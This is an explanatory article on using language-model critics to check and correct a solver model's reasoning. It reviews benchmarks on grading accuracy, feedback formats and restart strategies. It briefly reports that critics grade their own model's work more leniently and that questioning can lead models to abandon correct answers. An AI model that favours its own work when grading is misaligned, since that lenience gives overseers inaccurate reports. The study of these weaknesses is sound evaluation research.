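Most of these tests use yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the MAPS Critic gives scores up to 5 and the loop relies on the differences between those scores. The closest evidence comes from Grayzel, who compared models' grades with those of human experts on the 0-to-7 scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model received a problem, a correct solution and the proof to grade.

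On a sample of 200 proofs, five models agreed with the human graders 80 to 88 percent of the time on whether a proof passed, meaning it scored 6 or 7, but a judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5 percent of the time. The models matched the humans less closely on the scores themselves, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.72 (1 means two graders put the proofs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated). Part of the mismatch arose because the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the humans often gave scores in between.

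So a model's score contains real information about quality, but small differences in score are not very reliable. A rule that sends back a stage scored 4 and accepts one scored 5 depends on such a difference. Grayzel's judges also had a correct solution to work from, which the critic in an ordinary pipeline lacks. The experiment ranked proofs against other proofs, whereas MAPS has to rank a caption against a physics formula. Agreement on proofs is only weak evidence that a model can do that.

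Models misgrade steps even on a three-level scale. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models label an agent's steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps were the hardest to label correctly, and the models tended to label them helpful. Often a step such as an exploratory search can't be judged until it is clear whether the agent uses the result.

### Long agent runs

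A mathematical proof is written out in full. An agent that repairs software or answers questions with a search engine produces a much longer record, in which each step includes an action and its result. To judge one step, the critic may need to know what was in a file the agent opened twenty steps earlier.

Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by tool-using agents on tasks such as looking up facts and handling customer requests. They had experts label all 8,509 agent steps, then tested how well 20 models could reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking on, matched 81.6 percent of the step labels and found the first error in 65.8 percent of the runs. Two human experts labelling the same steps independently agreed 89.1 percent of the time, only 7.5 percentage points more than the best model's match on step labels.

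The gap between 81.6 and 65.8 percent arises because the steps that depend on an agent's mistake also count as harmful, so a critic can label many steps correctly without locating the first error. The 65.8 percent is a generous figure because it includes runs with no error, which a critic gets right by finding nothing. Like the weaker models in Hard2Verify, the critics leaned towards approval.

Runs in AgentProcessBench average between about 3 and 16 agent steps, depending on the task and the outcome. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested longer runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps in total. Agents fix software in 600 of the runs, work at a computer's command line in 721, and analyse biological data in 102. The software and command-line runs average about 30 steps and go up to 200. Two people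 independently marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the first decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led it away from a solution. A third person settled disagreements.

Six models then judged the runs, and the table shows the results for four of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of runs.

| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, computer use | Correct software runs faulted | Failed software runs missed |
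|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 48% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 55% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 34% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 17% | 68% |

Every judge found the first mistake in less than a third of the failed runs of either kind. The two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, were in the same range. The judges were often close, though. GPT-5.5, for example, came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7 percent of the failed software runs. On the biology runs, where failed attempts averaged only 12 steps, it found the exact step 63.2 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues report that the judges' errors also grow with the length of the run within each kind of task, which would mean the difference isn't due only to subject.

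They conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, citing F1 scores of up to 69.9 percent for software and 88.2 percent for computer use. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that had failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged. Detection is easier, but these scores overstate how well the judges did it, because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs had failed. A judge that flagged every run without reading it would have scored about 68 percent on software and 86 percent on computer use. On computer use, the four judges in the table wrongly flagged between 51 and 80 percent of the correct runs.

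A critic has to be very nearly perfect on each step to grade long runs reasonably well, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If GPT-5.5 judged each step independently, a false-alarm rate of only about 2.2 percent per step would be enough to fault 55 percent of correct software runs.

Some failures also have no clear first mistake. In about 43 percent of the failed runs in the larger collection from which TRAVERSE comes, annotators found no single decisive error; the agent failed gradually through several weak decisions. A critic that looks for one step to restart from has no right answer for these runs, and the localization scores exclude them.

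Training can improve on the general-purpose judges. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on human step labels, and report that it finds the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. They don't state its localization score in the text, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also tested Scout on a related task, in which it reads several complete attempts and picks one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8 percent for a single attempt to 90.2 percent, while picking with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Scout raised success from 75.6 to 78.0 percent. These results suggest that Scout's judgement is useful, although choosing among finished attempts is easier than finding the step to redo.

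Long documents cause similar difficulties even when no agent is involved. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took published machine-learning papers, used language models to insert errors that undermined a central claim, and then asked five models to find the faulty passage. GPT-5, the best of them, included it among its top ten candidates in 39.1 percent of cases and among its top three in 19.2 percent.

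Developers have since released newer models, which may well score higher than these judges. Across the tests, the strongest critics are good at judging short, complete pieces of reasoning, but they become less reliable as the work gets longer and depends more on things outside the text.

### When the critic is the solver's own model

In all of these tests except part of Hard2Verify, the critic mostly graded work by other models or by people. Many pipelines, including MAPS, use the same model to produce the work and grade it, which could make the grades less reliable. The model might grade its own work more leniently than someone else's, or repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

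In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) designed an experiment to isolate the leniency. He put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and had the model continue from there. Because the problem and the error were identical, a model that corrected the error only in the user's message evidently knew enough to fix it in its own reply.

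He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when errors appear in its own replies instead of the user's messages. For example, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages, but from only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before answering. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as an answer off by one, to real mistakes from model-written solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

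Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7 percent of cases when the error was in its own reply, and in 86.8 percent when "Wait" followed the error. With its thinking mode on, it reached the right answer in 84.3 percent of cases without the added word. Other reasoning models also had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data, since ordinary training examples hardly ever show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

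This result mostly favors pipelines with a separate critic. The critic receives the solver's text in a new message, the condition in which models did better, and Tsui suggests that passing work between agents may partly avoid the blind spot. Using one model for both roles is therefore less of a problem than having it continue its own text.

But the 64.5 percent figure comes from planted errors, and real ones are harder to correct. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. Tsui did not ask the models to look for errors, though, and a critic that is asked to might catch more.

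Similarly, in the long-task runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that noticed their first mistake usually did so because a program or test returned an error message. Without such a signal, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

### Preference for one's own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. A critic's leniency towards its own model's drafts matters most on tasks like these, where the drafts often fall short and a lenient critic would accept them.

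Hard2Verify provides some evidence of such favouritism from models grading their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's, so it wrongly failed GPT-5's correct steps about twice as often as its own. GPT-5 also favoured its own correct steps, but by a smaller margin.

On incorrect steps, however, Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This could reflect self-preference, but Gemini's mistakes also seem to have been subtler, since GPT-5 caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions too. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, were best at spotting Claude Sonnet 4's errors. To separate self-preference from error difficulty, researchers would need equally difficult errors from each model, which 200 solutions of varying quality don't provide.

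These results are also somewhat encouraging for self-checking, because the models recognised some of their own errors. Pandit and colleagues found that, on nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately when checking its own solution was higher than the share it had got right when solving the problem. The two shares would have been equal if the model had approved every step.

### Errors that different models share

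Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. Grayzel's data allow a rough check of this. To grade 1,000 proofs, he used three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Human experts had failed 659 of the proofs. The published figures imply that GPT-OSS wrongly passed about 18 percent of these, DeepSeek about 10 percent and Gemma about 28 percent.

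If the three models' misses were independent, all three would have passed the same flawed proof only about 3 times in 659. The figures imply that it happened about 45 times, so adding a second and third model removed far fewer misses than it would have if their misses were independent. Some of these proofs may have had faults that anyone would find hard to see, or debatable human grades, and the models may have learned from similar data.

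Critics from other companies still removed some errors. When all three critics had to pass a proof, about one in seven of the accepted proofs was flawed, compared with more than one in four under a majority vote. But the unanimous rule also rejected 22 percent of the proofs that humans had passed, while the majority vote rejected 9 percent. A developer who adds critics from other companies therefore has to choose between accepting fewer flawed proofs and rejecting fewer sound ones.

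Repeating the same critic helps less than letting it think longer. Pandit and colleagues took the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B on each step, which hardly changed its score. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time. Letting the model think longer before a single verdict raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on the combined measure that penalises uneven critics.

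Varying the instructions can be more effective. Naik and colleagues built a panel from a single model by giving it 12 prompts. Five were copies of a general grading prompt, and seven assigned specific tasks, such as checking how the proof used known theorems or arguing against the proof. The panel accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. For Qwen3.5-35B, this raised balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the level of the leading closed models. However, each check requires 12 model calls, and Naik and colleagues chose the prompts and threshold using several hundred human-graded proofs.

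## What the critic says and whether the solver acts on it

When a critic correctly identifies a wrong step, the solver still has to fix it. The critic's feedback can range from a single number to a finished correction, and the solver may misread, ignore or misapply it.

### Five forms of feedback

In the pencil problem, the solver wrote 144 − 38 = 116 and ended with 58 pencils per class. A critic could respond in at least five ways:

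| Form | Example | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "2 out of 5" | Work out what is wrong and fix it |
| Verdict on the answer | "58 is wrong" | Find the error and fix it |
| Comment on a step | "Step 2: recheck the subtraction" | Redo the subtraction and what follows |
| Socratic question | "What assumption are you making here?" | Decide whether the question points to an error, then fix it |
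| Direct correction | "Step 2 should be 144 − 38 = 106" | Copy the correction and redo step 3 |

More specific feedback leaves the solver less to work out, but it gives the critic more chances to make a mistake. For example, a critic might detect that a result of 58 is wrong without being able to identify the step that caused the error. It can correctly reject the result, but if it has to name a step, it may name the wrong one.

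A bare score is more useful to the program that decides whether to continue than to the solver, since a 4 could mean a missing unit or a doubtful step. The same may be true of a bare verdict. *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (2025) compared two uses of the information that an answer was wrong: writing it into the solver's prompt, and just using it to trigger a fresh attempt. The trigger gave higher accuracy. (The verdicts were accurate ones, standing in for feedback from users.)

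A direct correction leaves the solver with the least to do, but the critic is then doing the solver's work for that step. If the critic writes 104 when the correct value is 106, the solver may copy the new error. If a strong critic's corrections raise a weak solver's score, the critic might have scored higher by answering the problem itself.

Socratic questions, which the MAPS Critic also asks, contain no fix, so the critic can't pass a wrong one to the solver. But a question doesn't indicate whether the step is wrong, and a solver that had correctly written 106 might take "What assumption are you making here?" as a hint to change it. The same question could help a solver that forgot the art room's pencils, but it is less useful for 116, which is an arithmetic slip with no assumption behind it.

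### How much detail helps

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) varied the amount of detail in correct feedback. GPT-4 attempted puzzles, and a program checked each attempt exactly. After a failure, the program reported only that the attempt was wrong, also gave the first error, or listed every error. GPT-4 could try each puzzle up to 15 times.

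| Puzzles solved, of 100 | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph colouring (linked points need different colours) | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld (plan how to restack blocks) | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same with disguised names) | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Naming the first error made a large difference only in Blocksworld, perhaps because a plan is a sequence of moves and those before the error may still be usable. Listing all the errors was never better than naming the first. Much of the improvement came from allowing more attempts and using a program to identify a correct one.

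When GPT-4 wrote the critiques, they were often false. Its comments on graph colouring cited edges that weren't in the graph. It also contradicted itself on the Game of 24. When shown expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6 percent of them but accepted only 79.1 percent. GPT-4 is an old model, and current critics do better on short problems, but the experiment shows why detailed feedback from a model needs to be tested separately from detailed feedback from a reliable program.

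Long comments can do harm even when the main point stays the same. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models revise translations in six language directions. A separate model, told to keep the score, main issue and recommendation, rewrote each piece of feedback in a short and a long version. The short versions kept only the points needed for a decision and were a little under half the original length.

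Short feedback led to better translations than long feedback in all 42 combinations of model and translation direction, averaging 83.30 versus 80.67 on an automatic quality scale. But the unrevised translations, averaged over a larger set, scored 83.46, so short feedback mainly avoided making translations worse. On a smaller sample, asking for a second version without feedback raised quality by 0.39 points.

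Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may draw the solver's attention to several things at once. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since length had almost no relation to quality among the short comments or among the long ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models that were given the right answer after a mistake and wrote themselves a hint. Longer hints went with fewer corrections, though that could also be because harder problems produce longer hints.

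### Questions compared with direct comments

No published experiment seems to compare the same criticism phrased as a question and as a statement, with everything else held fixed. Liu and colleagues varied tone, layout and detail, but didn't test questions.

The closest designs involve people. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), participants wrote a maths problem, received feedback from a language model and revised it. One group got two guiding questions and the other got two alternative versions of their problem, with the same evaluation criteria and the same rule for choosing what to comment on. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) had 400 adults practise setting up equations and compared Socratic tutoring with explanations of each person's error. These experiments measure how people learn or revise, and a model that keeps nothing from one problem to the next may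 respond differently. But researchers could reuse the first design almost unchanged, with a solver model in place of the participants.

For models, the nearest evidence comes from a set-up with the roles reversed. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a solver partway through a maths problem and had it ask a question. A "teacher", usually another copy of the same model, replied, and the solver rewrote the step. In the version with the most careful selection of when to interrupt, about half of the interruptions came during problems the solver would otherwise have got wrong.

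The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with a net change of 0.22 points across all the interrupted solutions. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points where all five of the solver's earlier answers had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points where all five had been right, and there were almost five times as many of the latter cases. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a perfect score can only fall and a zero can only rise. Still, Luo and colleagues think that asking a question signals doubt about the work so far, which prompts the solver to change it. The teacher itself rarely gave the solver a reason to do so, correcting it in only 3 to 6 percent of replies by a simple word-matching count on one set of problems.

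*Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer lowers its accuracy. There is some evidence, then, that questions can lead a model to change correct work, but none yet on whether they do this more than equally mistaken comments do.

### Verbal Process Supervision

Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compares comments on each step with comments on the final answer. The step-level method, Verbal Process Supervision, works like this:

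1. The solver writes a step-by-step solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, and labels each step correct, partly correct or incorrect. It describes what is wrong with a partly correct step and gives a correction for an incorrect one.
3. If the critic accepts every step and the answer, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the solver writes a new solution, keeping the steps labelled correct.
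5. The loop repeats for up to R rounds, with R between 1 and 4 in the experiments.

In symbols, step 4 is

τ(r+1) ~ π( · | x, τ(r), c(r))

where x is the problem, τ(r) the current solution, c(r) the critique and π the solver. The sign ~ means that the solver generates the new solution afresh with the other three in its prompt. It is supposed to keep the correct steps, but nothing in the formula forces it to. If the loop reaches its limit, the last solution goes out without another check. The critic never sees a gold label.

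In the answer-level version, the same critic receives only the final answer and writes two or three sentences that mention no steps or equations. Chen calls this version Reflexion, after the earlier system.

The main comparison uses 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition maths problems (AIME 2025) and programming problems from LiveCodeBench V6. The solver and critic are the same model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but the critic is set to reason for longer.

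| Accuracy, percent | Solver alone | Answer-level comments | Step-level comments | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.8 | 86.4 | 94.9 | 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | – | 37.9 | 50.0 | 12.1 |

Chen attributes these differences of 8.5 to 12.1 points to whether the critic comments on individual steps or on the whole answer, and also reports smaller leads for step-level comments over a vote among five answers. On GPQA, though, most of the 8.5-point difference arises because answer-level comments lowered the solver's accuracy. Step-level comments raised it by only 2.1 points, or about four questions, compared with the solver alone.

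The two critics also differ in more than the level of their comments. In an example from AIME, the solver had the right method but counted one case twice. The answer-level critic told it to try a different way of counting, and the solver abandoned its method and made a new error. The step-level critic approved steps 1 to 4, explained the double count in step 5 and told the solver to subtract 1. This critic had read the whole solution, and its comment supplied the correction as well as locating the error. A fairer test would show both critics the full solution and include a step-level critic that isn't allowed to give corrections.

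The paper's other main claim is that the method helps more when the critic is much better than the solver at the task. Chen measures the critic's lead as its accuracy working alone minus the solver's, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between this lead and the gain from the loop. But across the 11 model pairs in the paper's tables, the correlation is only about 0.64. Nearly all of that correlation comes from two pairs with the same weak solver on AIME, where the critic led by 77.5 and 66.6 points and the loop gained 58.3 and 51.6. Without those two pairs, the correlation is about 0.09. The largest gain, 63.3 points, came from a pair in which the critic had no lead.

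That gain is doubtful. It is measured from the solver's 26.7 percent on AIME, but the same table gives 88.9 percent for a vote among five of that solver's answers. One run on 30 problems can't produce 88.9 percent, since 26 right answers make 86.7 percent and 27 make 90. The score is also implausibly high, because five answers from a solver that is right 26.7 percent of the time would include a right one on at most about 79 percent of problems, on average. Even a perfect way of choosing among them wouldn't be expected to score higher than that. The solver's own accuracy under the same conditions was probably well above 26.7 percent, which would make the real gain much smaller.

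All the results come from single runs, and on AIME one problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper also reports each pair at whichever number of rounds scored best on the test problems, which uses gold labels to tune the system. This raises the reported scores of some pairs, but not the three in the main comparison, which did as well with four rounds as with any other number. Five of the 11 pairs scored below the solver alone even at their best number of rounds, and six did when every pair used four rounds.

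Some of the losses are very large. On the programming problems, one solver scored 78.9 percent alone and at most 15.4 percent in the loop. Chen argues that a critic can't see errors that only appear when a program runs. That could explain why the critic's comments fail to help, but not why they would break so many working programs. The solver may have run under different conditions alone and in the loop.

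A simpler objection to using a stronger critic this way is that, in all nine pairs with two different models, the critic scored higher working alone than the loop did. Gemma 4, for instance, raised a weak solver on AIME from 11.7 to 70.0 percent, but scored 89.2 percent when it solved the problems itself. Unless the critic is unavailable as a solver, a developer would do better to use its answers. Only the pairs that used one model in both roles scored higher than their critic did alone.

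### Acting on correct feedback

When a loop fails, the critic may have given bad feedback or the solver may have failed to use good feedback. One way to distinguish these causes is to guarantee that the feedback is good and count the errors that remain.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, did this with writing tasks that a program can check completely. One kind of task required an exact word count and certain phrases, another required given words in given places, and a third combined a required number of sentences with other limits, such as forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, for example that the text was seven words too long. The models could revise up to eight times, and a draft counted as a success only if it met all the requirements.

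Nineteen models attempted 480 tasks of each kind. Their average success ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 percent. The table shows seven of them:

| Success within eight revisions, percent | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
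| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two leading models hardly ever failed, so using a complete and correct report on this kind of task is nearly a solved problem for them. Being newer or larger doesn't guarantee this, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than Qwen3.7 Plus, a 2026 model.

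Better first drafts don't explain these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, another small model, revised the same GLM-4 drafts, Llama succeeded on 85.4 percent of the exact-length tasks and GLM-4 on 8.3 percent. In a separate test of single revisions, Jiang and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten a text by a set number of words. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged for requests from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

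Between 79 and 90 percent of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Deleting the earlier drafts and reports from the prompt helped two models stop repeating themselves on the exact-length tasks. The rate at which they produced a new draft at the next step rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rate rose by only 11 and 5 points. A loop that checks only whether the solver has changed its work could therefore overstate progress.

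Feedback on word or sentence counts is easier to act on than feedback on a proof. A comment such as "seven words too long" gives the exact distance from the target, and many different edits would fix the problem. In a reasoning problem, the solver may interpret the criticism correctly and still lack the knowledge to fix the error.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case with models from early 2025 or earlier. Whenever a solver got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and, if there was one, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the critique gave it away. The solver then tried again, up to ten times. The experiment measures how well solvers use unusually well-informed comments. Because it used gold labels to choose which answers to send back, its scores don't show what a loop would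 achieve without gold labels.

These comments raised accuracy much more than a bare verdict did. After ten attempts with the critiques, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, reached 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, 26.7 points above its score when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA it reached 96.5 percent, 10.6 points higher than with the bare verdict. A model could solve these four-option questions just by ruling out rejected options, but on multiple-choice questions the models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected.

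The solvers still fell short of the accuracy the researchers estimated they would reach by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best remained 15 to 25 points below that estimate. For two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers had another model sort the remaining errors by cause. It attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the critique was clear and correct but the solver didn't use it properly. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 96 percent of the time. Some of the percentages are probably based on only a few problems, since both versions had already solved most of the questions.

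On MMLU Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the critique was faulty or unclear in about three in ten of the persistent failures, even though the critic had the correct answer. A critic without the answer would presumably do worse.

"Resistance" may also be a misleading name, because it covers both solvers that stick to their answer and solvers that try to follow the advice but can't. On multiplication with an unfamiliar set of rules, no model scored above 20 percent after ten attempts, which suggests that the models were unable to apply the feedback rather than unwilling. The researchers found little evidence that solvers used feedback less well when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the topic was more familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

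Weaker solvers tend to gain more from being told what is wrong, but they also leave more unfixed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without outside feedback. On realistic examples, pointing out the problems raised the share fixed from 26 to 53 percent for a small model and from 70 to 89 percent for a large one.

*Feedback Friction* raised the solver's accuracy, though not to the estimated limit, by generating 25 new answers at a time, discarding any the solver had already tried and picking one of the rest at random. Discarding earlier answers worked because the gold label had shown that they were all wrong. Without gold labels, the same rule would stop the solver from returning to a right answer that the critic had wrongly rejected.

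## Going back: which step to redo and what to keep

When a critic reports a fault, the pipeline has to decide how much of the solution to discard. The error may survive if too much is kept, but discarding more than necessary makes the solver redo good work, which it may spoil.

Suppose a school wants to know what each pupil should pay for a museum trip. Three classes of 28 pupils are going, with 6 teachers. Coaches have 40 seats and cost $250 each. Tickets cost $8 for pupils and $12 for teachers. A grant pays $150 and the pupils share the rest. The solver writes:

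1. 3 × 28 = 84 pupils
2. 84 + 6 = 90 people
3. 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25, so 3 coaches
4. 3 × 250 = 650 for the coaches
5. 84 × 8 = 672 for pupils' tickets
6. 6 × 12 = 72 for teachers' tickets
7. 650 + 672 + 72 = 1,394 in total
8. 1,394 − 150 = 1,244 after the grant
9. 1,244 ÷ 84 = 14.81
10. Each pupil pays $14.81.

The first error is in step 4, where the coaches should cost $750. The right answer is $16.

### Four ways to repair a solution

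The smallest repair is to edit the text. The solver replaces 650 with 750, but it must also change the numbers in steps 7 to 10 or the solution will contradict itself. Editing therefore suits mistakes that few later steps depend on. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), small edits corrected up to 39 percent of errors in one type of question by fixing facts, but they rarely repaired reasoning with the wrong structure.

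A pipeline can also redo a single stage, as MAPS does with the lowest-scored one. Here the solver would recalculate the number of coaches and everything in steps 7 to 10 that uses that number, but keep the ticket costs from steps 5 and 6. This requires a record of which steps depend on which.

Backtracking to the first error needs no such record. The pipeline keeps steps 1 to 3, and the solver rewrites the rest, including the two ticket calculations that were correct.

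Starting over wastes the most work, but it lets the solver choose a different method. *ThinkTwice* (2026) describes cases where a full rewrite replaced an unpromising approach with a better one. Backtracking to the first error can't do this if the solver chose the approach in an earlier step that contains no error. In *GLoRe* (2024), full rewrites and restarts from the first error each fixed 28 percent of wrong answers to grade-school maths problems. Together they fixed 41 percent, because they succeeded on partly different problems. A pipeline would reach 41 percent only if it always kept the right one of the two new versions.

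### Restarting at step 2, 4 or 7

If the pipeline backtracks, the result depends on which step the critic names:

| Step named | Steps kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The solver redoes two correct steps as well as the wrong one, and can still reach $16 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | The solver redoes only the wrong step and those after it, and can reach $16 |
| 7 | 1 to 6 | The solver keeps 650, adds up the costs correctly and gets $14.81 again |

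Restarting too early usually does less harm than restarting too late. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 4, and the solver gets each step right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it restarts from step 4, it completes the remaining seven steps without error about 81 percent of the time (0.97⁷). If it restarts from step 2, it must write nine steps, and the chance falls to about 76 percent (0.97⁹). If it restarts from step 7, it keeps the old error and reaches the wrong answer even with perfect arithmetic, unless it notices that error.

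A critic can easily name step 7 by mistake, because that is where the solution first shows a total different from the 1,494 the critic gets by adding up the costs itself. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports a similar delay in model-written reasoning: a substantial share of its restarts had to go back more than one step from where the problem became apparent.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues measured how much late restarts reduce success on programming problems. A small open model chose restart points in its own failed solutions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged where the first error was. About half of the restarts were early enough to remove that error. In those cases, at least one of four new attempts succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when the restart kept the error.

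The 16.3 percent shows that a solver can sometimes recover from an error it has kept. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the correct reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the insertion came early. But all nine models had already solved these problems, and the errors were not their own. A solver may be less likely to notice an error it made itself on a problem it finds hard.

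### Why the lowest score can point to the wrong step

Suppose the critic gives the ten steps these scores out of 5:

5, 5, 4, 3, 5, 5, 2, 4, 4, 1

Step 10 gets a 1 because the final price is wrong. Step 7 gets a 2 because the total is $100 too low. Step 4 gets a 3 because the method is right and only the multiplication is off, and step 3 loses a point for not explaining why 2.25 becomes 3. All of these grades are defensible, but the MAPS rule of returning to the lowest score would choose step 10, where the solver can only copy the wrong price again. A better rule for a chain of dependent steps is to return to the earliest step j whose score s_j is below a threshold τ:

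k = min { j : s_j < τ }

With τ = 4, this gives step 4. With τ = 5, it gives step 3, so the pipeline redoes one step unnecessarily. The rule is more prone to false alarms near the start of a solution, but these lead to an early restart, which still removes the error.

A critic can also score everything written so far instead of one step at a time. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to estimate the probability that the solution so far contains an error. In the trip problem, a good estimate would jump at step 4 and stay high, marking step 4 as the restart point. This is less straightforward when the solver goes back and corrects itself, because an early mistake then no longer makes the answer wrong.

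### Finding errors and correcting them

The finding that models correct errors better than they find them goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested the two abilities separately. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. People marked the first mistake in solutions to four kinds of puzzle, and a program did so for the fifth. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding these mistakes, was right 52.9 percent of the time.

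To test correction alone, Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of the mistake:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution with its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 0.
2. The gold label shows the first wrong step. If there isn't one, the solution stands.
3. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes the step again at temperature 1, which makes a different result more likely.
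4. If the new step is identical to the old one, the program tries another, up to a limit of eight.
5. PaLM 2 writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

PaLM 2 receives no comment on what was wrong. For comparison, Tyen and colleagues also ran the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

| Puzzle | Correction rate, true location | Correction rate, random location | Corruption rate, true location | Corruption rate, random location |
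|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Restarting from the error's known location corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random step. Random restarts still fixed some answers, partly because the solver got a second chance and partly because some restarts were early enough to redo the error. Even with the true location, 56 to 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result.

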